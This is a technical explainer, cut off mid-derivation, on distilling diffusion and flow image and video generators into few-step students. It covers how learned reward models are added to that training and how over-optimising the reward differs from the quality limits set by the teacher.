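# Reward over-optimisation and the quality bottleneck in distilled generative models

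## What are distilled generative models and learned rewards?

A distilled generative model is trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps. Most image and video generators today are diffusion models, or closely related flow models, which generate an output by removing noise in dozens of small steps. Distillation trains a second network, the student, to produce a similar output to the original model, the teacher, in one to eight steps. The student's outputs are usually somewhat worse than the teacher's. A common way to improve them is to use a learned reward, which is a separate network that scores each output. The score is meant to predict how much people would like the output or how well it fits the prompt. The student is then trained to produce outputs with higher scores. This improves the outputs up to a point, after which the scores keep rising while the outputs get worse.

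### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns from spoiled images. During training, a program takes a real image $x$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, which looks like television static:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the image remains at time $t$, from nearly all of it when $t$ is small to almost none when $t$ is largest. The network receives $x_t$, the time and usually a text prompt, and learns to estimate the clean image. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards a new estimate from the network.

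It moves only part of the way because the early estimates are poor. Many images are compatible with heavy noise, so the network's best single estimate is roughly their average, which is a blur. The estimate sharpens as the noise decreases.

The same estimate also yields the score function, which one kind of distillation relies on. This is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, or in plainer terms the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more typical of the training data. If $\mu(x_t,t)$ is the network's clean estimate, the score is $s(x_t,t) = -(x_t - \alpha_t\,\mu(x_t,t))/\sigma_t^2$. (It has nothing to do with the scores that reward models give. The field uses one word for both.)

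A sampler can also follow a deterministic path, the solution of an ordinary differential equation, so that each starting noise sample leads to exactly one image. Flow models learn the velocity along such a path directly. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which training joins each image $x_0$ to a noise sample $\epsilon$ by a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. Many such lines pass through any one region, and the network can only learn their average direction. Its paths therefore bend, so flow models also typically need tens of steps.

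Each step is a full pass through a large network, and the steps must run in sequence because each needs the previous one's result. Better samplers cut the number of steps from a thousand to between 20 and 50, but Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, note that going much lower with the same network often ruins the output. They timed Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, at 2,590 milliseconds per image and their one-step student at 90 milliseconds.

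### Latent space and guidance

Running this process on pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved it into a latent space, the compressed representation that an autoencoder learns. An encoder shrinks the image (at a factor of 8, a square 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide), the diffusion model works on the grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels in a single pass. *PiD* (2026) lists several newer generators, not all of them diffusion models, that use the same kind of decoder to produce the final image. Most reward models score pixels, so the reward gradient has to pass back through the decoder to reach the generator.

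Classifier-free guidance makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to work both with a prompt $c$ and without one, by blanking the prompt at random during training. At sampling time they combine the two noise predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

The result starts from the prediction made with the prompt and moves further away from the prediction made without it. Each step now takes two predictions, so fifty steps require a hundred network evaluations.

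A larger $w$ gives cleaner but less varied images. In a toy example with three classes of points, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance concentrates most of the probability in small regions far from the other classes. The plots in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) show a similar effect, in which outliers disappear and samples cluster near the centre of the distribution. People tend to prefer the images made with stronger guidance. When Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues collected choices from users of an image-generation app for *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a guidance scale of 9 usually beat a scale of 3. Guidance therefore removes some variety from the teacher's images before distillation or any reward is applied.

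### Two ways to train a student

The obvious method is to run the teacher millions of times, store each starting noise with the image it produced, and train the student to reproduce the pairs. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, estimate that generating one pair with SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, takes about 5 seconds, or about 700 days on a single A100 GPU for 12 million prompts. The student also has to learn to do in one step what the teacher does in dozens, and it learns this imperfectly.

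Consistency distillation instead trains the student to jump from any point on the teacher's sampling path to the path's end. Since all the points on one path lead to the same image, the jumps ought to agree. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, call this self-consistency:

$$f(x_t, t) = f(x_{t'}, t') \quad \text{for all } t, t' \text{ on the same path}$$

A function that returned the same grey square for every input would satisfy the equation as well. A boundary condition rules that out: at the very end of the path, where almost no noise remains, $f$ must return its input unchanged. The training loss compares two neighbouring points:

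$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t_n)\, d\big(f_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}}, t_{n+1}),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat{x}_{t_n}, t_n)\big)\right]$$

To compute the loss, the program adds noise to a real image up to level $t_{n+1}$ and uses the teacher to take one step back along the path, to $\hat{x}_{t_n}$. The student then predicts the path's endpoint from both points, and training reduces the distance $d$ between the two predictions. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 1. The parameters $\theta^-$ are a slow running average of the student's own parameters $\theta$, which keeps the training target stable. The boundary condition fixes the correct output at the lowest noise level, and training extends this correctness level by level to pure noise.

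Text-to-image and text-to-video models use the same loss in latent space, with two changes. The teacher takes a longer step along the path, and that step includes guidance, so the student learns the guided result directly and no longer needs two predictions per step. *T2V-Turbo* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a video system, skips 20 time points at once and samples the guidance scale between 5 and 15. This method is still in use, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same loss, including guidance.

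A trained consistency model can produce an image in one jump. It can also take longer to produce a better image by adding some noise back and jumping again, which is how most students with two to eight steps work. The loss already computes a single jump at every training step, so a reward model can score the result during training.

Distribution matching distillation, or DMD, drops the demand that a given noise lead to the same image as before. The student may send each noise wherever it likes, provided that its outputs as a whole follow the teacher's distribution. The quantity to shrink is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the student often makes images that the teacher would almost never make. Nobody can compute it directly for images, but its gradient has a convenient form. Leaving out a weighting factor, it is:

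$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t, t) - s_{\text{student}}(x_t, t)\big)\, \frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $G_\theta(z)$ is the image the student makes from noise $z$, and $x_t$ is that image with fresh noise added. The teacher's and student's scores each point towards images more typical of that model. Training moves each output in the direction of the teacher's score minus the student's. The teacher stays frozen, while a second diffusion model, which keeps training on the student's latest outputs, supplies the student's score. Without the added noise, the two distributions would barely overlap, and the scores would be useless where they did not.

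Subtracting the student's score also keeps the outputs apart. When Yin and colleagues followed the teacher's score alone in a toy example with two peaks, every sample fell onto the nearest peak. Subtracting the student's score spread the samples out, but only over one of the two peaks. Adding a loss on stored noise–image pairs recovered the other. Their 2024 version drops the stored pairs. It makes five updates to the model that tracks the student for every update to the student, and adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It also extends the method from one step to four. *R_dm* (2026) and Huang and colleagues still start from the same difference of scores.

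### Reward models

A reward model usually learns from pairs. Annotators see two images for one prompt and pick the better, and the network learns to give the winner the higher number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, use the standard loss for this, which with $c$ for the prompt, $x_w$ for the preferred image and $x_l$ for the other reads:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(c, x_w) - r_\theta(c, x_l)\big)\right]$$

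The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the first image. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding ten points to every image's score for a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged. As a result, no particular score means that an image is good enough.

Not everything that goes by the name of reward model learned this way. Six recur in the work on distilled generators:

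| Model | What it scores | Trained on human preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Image and prompt | No. CLIP, the network behind it, learned to match images with their captions |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | Yes: 136,892 pairs, ranked by trained annotators |
| PickScore | Image and prompt | Yes: 583,747 choices by users of the Pick-a-Pic app |
| HPSv2.1 | Image and prompt | Yes: an update of HPSv2, trained on higher-quality data |
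| ViCLIP | Video and text | No. It learned to match videos with descriptions |
| InternVideo2 | Video and text | No. It too learned to match videos with text |

HPS stands for Human Preference Score, and the *HPS v2* release notes date version 2.1 to 2024. The successor, *HPSv3* (2025), is a much larger project built on a vision-language model and 1.17 million annotated comparisons. The list includes video models because an image reward scores one frame at a time and cannot measure motion. T2V-Turbo therefore uses HPSv2.1 on single frames and either ViCLIP or InternVideo2 on the whole clip. These video models are only loosely rewards, because they measure whether a clip fits its description and were not trained on human preferences.

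Preference-trained models predict people's choices only moderately well, but about as well as other people do. On its own test set, ImageReward picked the preferred image 65.1 percent of the time, against 54.8 percent for CLIPScore, and two annotators agreed with each other in 65.3 percent of cases. On choices made by app users, PickScore reached 70.5 percent, compared with 68.0 for human experts, 60.8 for the plain CLIP model and 56.8 for random guessing, which exceeds 50 because ties earn half a point. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but explain that the experts did not know what the users had wanted. They also observe that PickScore sometimes chooses a prettier image over one that follows the prompt more closely. All of these tests used images from generators that had not been trained to raise the tested model's score.

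### How researchers measure the result

Five measures come up repeatedly.

- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the mean and covariance of features from an image-recognition network. Lower is better.
- VBench grades text-to-video models on 16 dimensions, seven for quality and nine for fit to the prompt, and combines them into a weighted total. One of the seven, dynamic degree, is how much the video moves.
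- DPG-Bench gives an image generator long, detailed prompts and has a question-answering model check which details appear. Higher is better.
- LPIPS diversity is the average perceptual distance, computed from a neural network's features, between images made from the same prompt. Higher means more varied.
- In a human comparison, people see outputs from two models for one prompt and choose. The result is a win rate.

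FID ignores the prompt and tracks human preferences poorly. Kirstain and colleagues found a correlation of −0.900 between FID's ranking of nine models and people's, which makes the two rankings almost the reverse of each other. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 across six models. Both groups were promoting a rival measure and both samples are small, but there is an independent reason to believe the results, because people like images made with strong guidance even though it worsens FID. FID's advantage is that the students discussed here do not train on it, whereas a reward model is a poor measure of a student trained to raise that model's score.

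VBench's total also needs careful reading, because a model can score well overall with videos that hardly move. T2V-Turbo reports a total of 80.58 for the commercial system Gen-2, with a dynamic degree of only 18.89. The open model ModelScopeT2V's videos move far more, with a dynamic degree of 66.39, but its total is 75.75.

### Over-optimisation and the quality bottleneck

Reward over-optimisation means raising a reward model's score past the point where real quality starts to fall. Many papers call it reward hacking. The quality bottleneck is the limit that a teacher's quality and the loss from taking fewer steps place on a student's quality, with or without a reward.

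Reward over-optimisation and the quality bottleneck are easy to confuse because the reward is usually added to fix the bottleneck. A bad four-step image from a reward-trained student does not show which of them caused the fault. The cleanest way to find out is to vary the weight on the reward while keeping everything else fixed. Faults present at weight zero come from the bottleneck, while faults that appear only as the weight rises and the reward score improves come from over-optimisation. This test needs a measure of quality other than the reward itself, and human comparison is the closest thing available.

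*Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the T2V-Turbo group, trained a few-step student directly on ImageReward and got images covered in fine, high-frequency noise. The noise went away when a second reward model, which works in latent space, was placed between ImageReward and the student, so too few steps cannot have caused it. *T2V-Turbo* shows the opposite case. A video student distilled from the model VideoCrafter2 without a reward model scored 73.97 on VBench against its teacher's 80.44, so exploiting a reward model cannot explain the lower score.

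## Why does a distilled model lose quality even without a reward?

The quality bottleneck comes from both the teacher's own limits and the quality lost by taking fewer steps. A distilled model can therefore turn out poor even with a good teacher, and better distillation cannot make up for a mediocre one.

### What each limit costs

Early consistency models clearly lost quality when they used fewer steps. As a baseline for their reward experiments, Li and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 into a latent consistency model, which works in latent space. The teacher reached an FID of 12.66 in 50 steps, and the student reached 19.05 in four. On photo prompts, the HPSv2.1 score fell from 24.37 to 19.17. FID and preference scores often disagree, so their agreement here is stronger evidence of a quality loss than either score alone.

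The results for video are less uniform. In the T2V-Turbo experiments, Li and colleagues set the VideoCrafter2 student beside a second one distilled without a reward:

| Model | VBench total | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 (teacher) | 80.44 | 42.50 | 63.13 | 67.22 |
| Its student | 73.97 | 42.50 | 54.56 | 52.72 |
| ModelScopeT2V (teacher) | 75.75 | 66.39 | 52.06 | 58.57 |
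| Its student | 75.84 | 46.11 | 48.99 | 61.98 |

The videos from VideoCrafter2's student have as much motion as its teacher's, but their frames look much worse. ModelScopeT2V's student did not fall in total score, but its videos move far less than its teacher's, and its score for fit to the prompt fell from 66.54 to 63.98. Stiller videos flicker and warp less, so gains in consistency and smoothness made up for these losses in the total. The better teacher also produced the student with the lower total, so distillation does not reduce every teacher's quality by the same amount.

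Measuring the teacher's effect requires keeping the student fixed and changing the teacher. *L2P-DMD* (Wu, Kolkin and colleagues, 2026) did this by distilling PixelDiT, a generator that produces pixels directly, from the 4-, 9- and 32-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2, a family of image models. As the teacher grew, the four-step student's HPSv3 score rose from 9.50 to 10.89 to 11.97, and its DPG-Bench score from 78.21 to 83.50 to 84.50. The model that tracks the student's outputs grew with the teacher, so the experiment measures the combined effect of both models.

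### Blur and accumulated error

According to *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026), a distilled student matches its teacher in one step if its outputs from pure noise have exactly the same distribution as the teacher's. Otherwise, a few more steps often help. An exact match is hard to achieve because the teacher determines the layout early and the details later, while a one-step student has to determine both at once.

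Trajectory methods, such as consistency distillation, train the student to predict where the teacher's path ends. Two very similar noise samples can lead to quite different images. A network that cannot follow such sharp changes minimises its squared error by predicting a blurry image between the two. In *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in early one-step students. Progressive distillation makes the jump each student must learn smaller by roughly halving the number of steps at each stage. Each student then becomes the next one's teacher and passes on its errors.

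Consistency distillation also passes errors along, but within a single training run. Because the student supplies its own training targets, a mistake made at low noise becomes part of the target at higher noise. Taking more steps during generation does not reliably correct these errors. When Park, Lee and Ye ran one consistency model with four, six, seven and eight steps in *Inference-Time Diffusion Model Distillation*, the extra steps did not guarantee a better fit to the prompt or more plausible objects. The researchers improved several kinds of student by letting the teacher correct the student's estimate in the first step only, which suggests that much of the error arises in that first, large step.

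Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *DOLLAR*, a paper on few-step video generation, that consistency distillation tends to give overly smooth results in large text-to-video models too.

### Dropped modes

Distribution matching avoids this kind of averaging because it never compares an output with one particular target image. Its weakness lies in the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a student distribution $q$ and a teacher distribution $p$, this is:

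$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Each kind of output counts in proportion to how often the student makes it. Suppose that, for the prompt "a dog", the teacher draws a black dog 49.5 percent of the time, a white dog 49.5 percent of the time, and a malformed mixture of the two in the remaining 1 percent. A student with the same proportions would have a divergence of zero. But suppose the student is too limited for that, and can draw both kinds only if a third of its outputs are malformed. It could also give up on white dogs and draw black ones perfectly. The table compares these two options, and adds the forward divergence, in which $p$ and $q$ change places:

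| Student | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Black dogs only | 0.70 | infinite |
| A third black, a third white, a third malformed | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL is lower for the student that never draws a white dog. The malformed images alone contribute $\tfrac{1}{3}\log(33.3) \approx 1.17$, because the teacher almost never makes them. The missing white dogs contribute nothing, since $q(x)$ is zero for them. Forward KL weights each kind of image by how often the teacher makes it, so omitting the white dogs makes it infinite. Reverse KL does not always lead to dropped modes. In this example, dropping the white dogs gives a lower reverse KL only if covering both kinds would make more than about 28 percent of the outputs malformed.

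Training can also get stuck with one mode missing. The student learns from its own samples, and if it generates no white dogs, few samples land where the teacher's score would pull them towards white dogs. *VDOT++* (2026) describes this vanishing pull as a particular problem early in training, when the student's and teacher's distributions barely overlap. *DistillAlign* (2026) also describes distribution matching as favouring the teacher's likeliest outputs over coverage. The student mainly loses variety, so each single image can still look excellent.

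Students with several steps have a further problem. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *eDMD*, point out that only the last step's output reaches the user, while the model that tracks the student usually trains on rough intermediate results as well. They split the correction that the student receives into three terms:

$$C = (A - D_p) + (D_p - D_q) + (D_q - D_\nu)$$

Each $D$ is the clean estimate that a perfect denoiser would give for one distribution: $p$ for the teacher, $q$ for the student's final outputs, and $\nu$ for the tracking model's training data. $A$ is the target actually used, normally the teacher's prediction with guidance. The intended term, $D_p - D_q$, moves the final outputs towards the teacher's. The term $D_q - D_\nu$ is an error that disappears only when $\nu = q$. Otherwise it keeps pushing the student even after the final outputs match the teacher's.

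Their remedy is to train the tracking model on final outputs only. They tested this change on a four-step student of FLUX.2-klein-4B, a small version of FLUX.2. Undoing it lowered the student's score on HPSv3++, a 2026 preference model, from 12.70 to 11.10, while repeated runs of the same set-up varied by only about 0.11. Part of the quality loss that seems to come from using fewer steps is therefore due to a correctable fault in the training method.

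### Unstable adversarial training

An adversarial method trains the student to fool a discriminator. Training can become unstable because each network changes in response to the other, so neither has a fixed target. Jiang and colleagues note that such methods need many tricks to keep training stable.

Yin and colleagues tested this in the ablations for DMD2, their 2024 method. On small ImageNet images, a one-step student had an FID of 2.56 with the adversarial loss alone, 2.61 with distribution matching alone and 1.51 with both. With SDXL as the teacher, removing distribution matching improved the four-step student's FID from 19.32 to 13.77. But the lower FID was a poor guide to quality, because CLIPScore fell from 0.332 to 0.307 and the images looked worse. Yin and colleagues explain that a purely adversarial method lacks a natural way to include guidance, which text-to-image models depend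 on.

Since the families fail in different ways, many newer methods combine them. Jiang and colleagues describe SANA-Sprint as combining consistency and adversarial training, and rCM as combining consistency distillation with distribution matching, which is meant to fix the quality problems of consistency models.

### Why imitation stops at the teacher

A perfectly distilled student would only match its teacher. The term $D_p - D_q$ is zero once the student's distribution equals the teacher's, and the consistency loss is zero once every jump lands at the end of the teacher's path. If the teacher often draws hands with six fingers, those hands are part of $p$, and a perfect student draws them equally often. An imperfect student might still beat its teacher on some measure, but the loss does not train it to do so.

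Training on real images can reduce this loss of quality. DMD2's discriminator learns from real images, so it does not inherit the teacher's errors. On ImageNet, the teacher's FID was 2.32 with a deterministic sampler and 1.36 with one that adds fresh noise as it runs, each using 511 network evaluations. The one-step student scored 2.61 without real images, 1.51 with them and 1.28 after longer training. Only the last score beats the teacher with both samplers. For the four-step SDXL student, adding the discriminator improved FID from 26.90 to 19.32, about level with the teacher's 19.36. FID somewhat overstates this benefit, because it also measures resemblance to real images. Park and colleagues warn that the real images may differ from those the teacher learned from, and that the student may then do worse on prompts unlike its new data.

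How the real data is used also matters. Consistency distillation starts from real images or videos too, but the teacher still determines where each path should end. Ding and colleagues nevertheless credit the consistency loss with helping their student outperform its teacher. The student's VBench total was 80.08 with distribution matching alone and 80.65 with the consistency loss added, compared with 80.25 for the teacher. A lead of 0.4 points is weak evidence, especially since VideoCrafter2's student lost more than six points with the same kind of loss.

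Some students beat their teachers without learning from real data, because the teacher's samples are not the best its network can produce. *Causal Self Forcing* (2026) gives an example from interactive video. When its teacher generates a long video, small errors build up and objects become distorted, especially beyond the five seconds the teacher was trained on. The student learns from the teacher's scores on the student's own videos rather than from the teacher's long videos, and it preserves the scene better.

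Guidance can also reduce quality. The term $A - D_p$ is the difference between the teacher's guided and plain predictions, and it does not vanish when the student matches the teacher. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) separates this term from distribution matching and concludes that it accounts for most of what the student gains from distillation, while distribution matching mainly stabilises training. In practice, the method therefore trains the student towards a sharpened version of the teacher's distribution. Jiang and colleagues show the effect in a one-step ImageNet student trained without a reward. Adding guidance at a scale of 1.5 raised its Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises the objects confidently, from 232 to 387, but worsened its FID from 2.13 to 5.20. Preference models tend to give higher scores to strongly guided images, so a student can outscore its teacher on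 preference without having learned anything new about the world.

The student's starting point also matters. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues started with a student derived from AsymFLUX, a pixel-space conversion of FLUX.2 that scores 14.80 on HPSv3. They distilled it using the original FLUX.2 as the teacher, and the student reached 14.84. Most of that quality probably came from the student's initial weights, since the teacher scores only 10.58. With AsymFLUX as the teacher, the student reached 14.64, slightly lower. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because latent space gives a less noisy training signal. The quality of a teacher's own images therefore does not reliably predict how good its student will be.

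### How large is the gap now?

At four steps, the best image students match or beat their teachers on preference scores. The remaining losses are mostly in how well their images fit the prompt.

How much quality a student loses, if any, depends heavily on the distillation method. Jiang and colleagues compared several students trained without a reward against teachers running 50 steps. The SDXL teacher scored 27.15 on HPSv2.1. A two-step latent consistency model scored 17.68, while DMD2 reached 26.60 in one step and 28.57 in four. With the newer SD3-Medium as the teacher, the four-step students scored slightly below the teacher's 28.40. DMD2 reached 27.37, and TDM, which matches distributions at several stages along the path, reached 27.75.

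Zhao and colleagues provide more recent figures. None of the students they trained saw real images, and they ran DMD2 without its discriminator:

| Model | Steps | HPSv3++ | CLIPScore | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium (teacher) | 28 | 8.55 | 0.3263 | 85.93 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 10.27 | 0.3210 | 84.77 |
| TDM | 4 | 10.39 | 0.3183 | 83.59 |
| eDMD | 4 | 11.17 | 0.3211 | 85.33 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B (teacher) | 50 | 9.79 | 0.3266 | 85.68 |
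| DMD2 | 4 | 11.10 | 0.3183 | 82.93 |
| TDM | 4 | 11.08 | 0.3223 | 84.36 |
| eDMD | 4 | 12.43 | 0.3260 | 86.41 |

Every student here beats its teacher on HPSv3++, but the margins are somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues reported the highest-scoring checkpoint for each student they trained. The student distilled from SD3-Medium with DMD2 scored 10.21 after 1,000 updates and 9.35 after 2,000. Even the lower score is above the teacher's 8.55, so the choice of checkpoint does not explain the whole lead.

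On SD3-Medium, Jiang and colleagues found that TDM scored below the teacher on HPSv2.1, while Zhao and colleagues found that it scored above, at 0.2996 against 0.2849. They used different prompts and ran the teacher for different numbers of steps, which may be enough to reverse a small difference. Both groups found that the distilled SD3-Medium students had lower CLIPScores than the teacher. Zhao and colleagues found the same for every method they ranked on all four of their teachers, including Qwen-Image-2.1, where eDMD came within 0.0006 of the teacher. The DPG-Bench results are more mixed, with eDMD scoring above the 9B teacher but below the SD3-Medium teacher.

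Going below four steps still visibly reduces quality. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) presents a two-step student of the eight-step Z-Image Turbo. The student comes close overall, but is less reliable with dense text, secondary objects and complex scenes. Its teacher is already a distilled model whose training included a reward, so this comparison shows only the loss from reducing eight steps to two. For video, *MobileWan* (2026) reports competitive VBench results with DMD2 in as few as two steps. It also reports a dynamic degree of 74.72, so these scores do not come from static videos.

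The limit that a teacher places on a student's quality has become easier to raise, because a student can now learn from several teachers. *StepX-OPD* (2026) trains a four-step student using several specialist models at once, for skills such as following instructions and rendering text. The student's average score exceeded that of Flow-OPD, a forty-step model, with both SD3.5-Medium and FLUX.1-dev as the base.

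## How is a learned reward added to distillation?

Imitation alone keeps a student close to its teacher, and a learned reward adds a training signal from outside the teacher. Nearly every design combines the reward with an anchor, any training term that keeps the student close to its teacher or to real data. The designs differ mainly in when the reward is introduced and how it is used to update the student's weights.

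### Why long sampling chains are a problem

Most reward models are neural networks, so a program can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. Backpropagation carries this gradient back through the reward model and the decoder to the generator's weights. In a slow diffusion model, however, the generator is a chain of dozens of network calls. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write the quantity to maximise as:

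$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[r\big(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c\big)\right]$$

Here "sample" means the whole run from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished image. To differentiate through this run, the program must store the intermediate values of every layer at every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 gigabytes of memory for a single step and about a terabyte for the full chain.

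They used two techniques to make this fit on one GPU. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction $BA$, so the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. This cut the trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate values and recalculates the rest when computing the gradient. This cut the memory further, to 15 gigabytes, but about doubled the computation per training step.

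Backpropagating through the full sampling chain caused other problems besides memory use. Clark and colleagues found that gradients could explode, and Prabhudesai and colleagues' model began generating the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Most methods therefore send the gradient through only part of the chain. Clark and colleagues use only the last $K$ steps, and found $K = 1$ the most compute-efficient. Xu and colleagues had earlier introduced ReFL, along with ImageReward. ReFL stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the clean image directly from there and scores that prediction. *ImageReFL* (2025) gives the usual range for this step as the last ten steps of a 40-step schedule.

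Backpropagating through only the last sampling step leaves out how the early steps influenced the score. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their fine-tuned weights during different parts of the sampling run and found that early steps mainly affect what the picture contains, while late steps mainly affect its fine detail. As a compromise, they backpropagate through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, at each update. For video, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports better results as $K$ grows from 1 to 4, but the gains shrink and peak memory rises from 56 to 75 gigabytes.

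### Reward inside consistency distillation

Consistency distillation avoids the long chain, because the single jump in its loss already gives the reward model a clean sample to score. Li and colleagues add the reward to the consistency loss like this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(\mathcal{D}(f_\theta(z_{t_{n+k}}, \omega, c, t_{n+k})),\, c\big)\right]$$

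Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder, $\omega$ is the guidance scale, $k$ is the number of time points that the teacher skips, and $\beta$ is the weight on the reward. Each training step computes the usual consistency loss, decodes the clean latent that the student's jump produces, and scores the resulting image against its caption. It then subtracts $\beta$ times the score from the loss and updates the student using the gradient of the total.

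The reward gradient passes through the reward model, the decoder and a single call to the student. The consistency loss is the anchor because it keeps pulling each jump towards the end of the teacher's path.

Adding the reward still takes a lot of memory. Li and colleagues trained their plain student with 32 images per GPU and their reward-trained students with 5, although they observed that batch size made little difference to the result.

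The value of $\beta$ also means little by itself because reward models use different numerical scales. Li and colleagues set it to 1 for ImageReward and HPSv2.1 and to 5 for CLIPScore and PickScore, but the second pair did not necessarily have five times the influence.

The scored image also differs from the one a user sees. During training, the student produces an image in one jump from a real image with noise added, whereas a user gets the result of two to four steps from pure noise. The student can hardly change the score when the training noise is light, because most of the real image remains, and its jump is least accurate when the noise is heavy. The design assumes that improving single jumps also improves the final image.

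### Reward after distillation

Another option is to finish the distillation and then tune the fast model. Ren, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-SD*, first distil the teacher by a form of consistency distillation that works on short segments of the path and gradually merges them. They then apply ReFL to the accelerated model, with a limit on each reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aes}} = \sum_d \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\; \alpha_d - r_d(x_0', c)\big)\right]$$

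The two rewards $r_d$ are ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, a network that rates how attractive an image looks. Once an image's score reaches the threshold $\alpha_d$, the loss for that reward and its gradient are both zero, so that loss stops pushing the score up. This is a crude but direct guard against over-optimisation. It only helps if the threshold is below the score at which quality starts to fall, and that score can't be determined from the loss itself.

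Ren and colleagues add a second kind of feedback that does not depend on taste. They add noise to a real photograph, have the model restore it, and use a segmentation network to outline each object in the result. The loss compares those outlines with human annotations of the original photograph, so a malformed body or a merged pair of objects increases the loss.

Ren and colleagues store what the model learns from this feedback in its own LoRA, separate from the one that holds the distillation, because feedback training can unintentionally shift the style of the outputs. Users can then merge the two LoRAs in any proportion.

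Tuning a distilled model with the ordinary diffusion loss makes its images blurry, as Miao, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization*. Under heavy noise, that loss pushes the model towards a blurry average, and a few-step model has too few later steps to sharpen it. Tuning the teacher and distilling again avoids the blur, but distilling SDXL with DMD2 takes 3,840 A100 GPU-hours, according to Miao and colleagues.

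Their alternative, pairwise sample optimization (PSO), trains on pairs of images for the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better image $x^+$ relative to the worse one $x^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\kappa\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+|c)} - \kappa\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-|c)}\right)\right]$$

The reference $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the distilled model, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the reference restrains the student. Miao and colleagues write $\beta$ for this weight, but it is not the reward weight used elsewhere in this section. The loss depends on how much each image's probability has changed since distillation, so it compares the student with its frozen copy and does not use the original teacher.

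Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image exactly, so PSO uses the probability of the steps that led to it. At each step except the last, the student predicts a clean image and then adds a known amount of random noise. The result therefore follows a Gaussian centred on a value the network determines, and its log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from that centre. The last step adds no noise, and PSO leaves it out of training.

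In the offline version, Miao and colleagues took the pairs from 851,293 existing human choices in the Pick-a-Pic data. In the online version, the student generates both images during training and the reward model, PickScore, ranks them. Training uses only this ranking, so it doesn't need the reward model's gradient.

### Reward joined with distribution matching

Distribution matching trains the student to copy the teacher's distribution $p$, including the images that people dislike. A natural change is to keep the method but replace the target. The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the teacher's probability for each image by the exponential of its reward:

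$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\beta = 0$ the target is the teacher, and a larger $\beta$ moves more probability to high-scoring images.

Now let $q$ be the student's distribution and take the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to the new target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(x) - \log \tilde p(x)\right]$$

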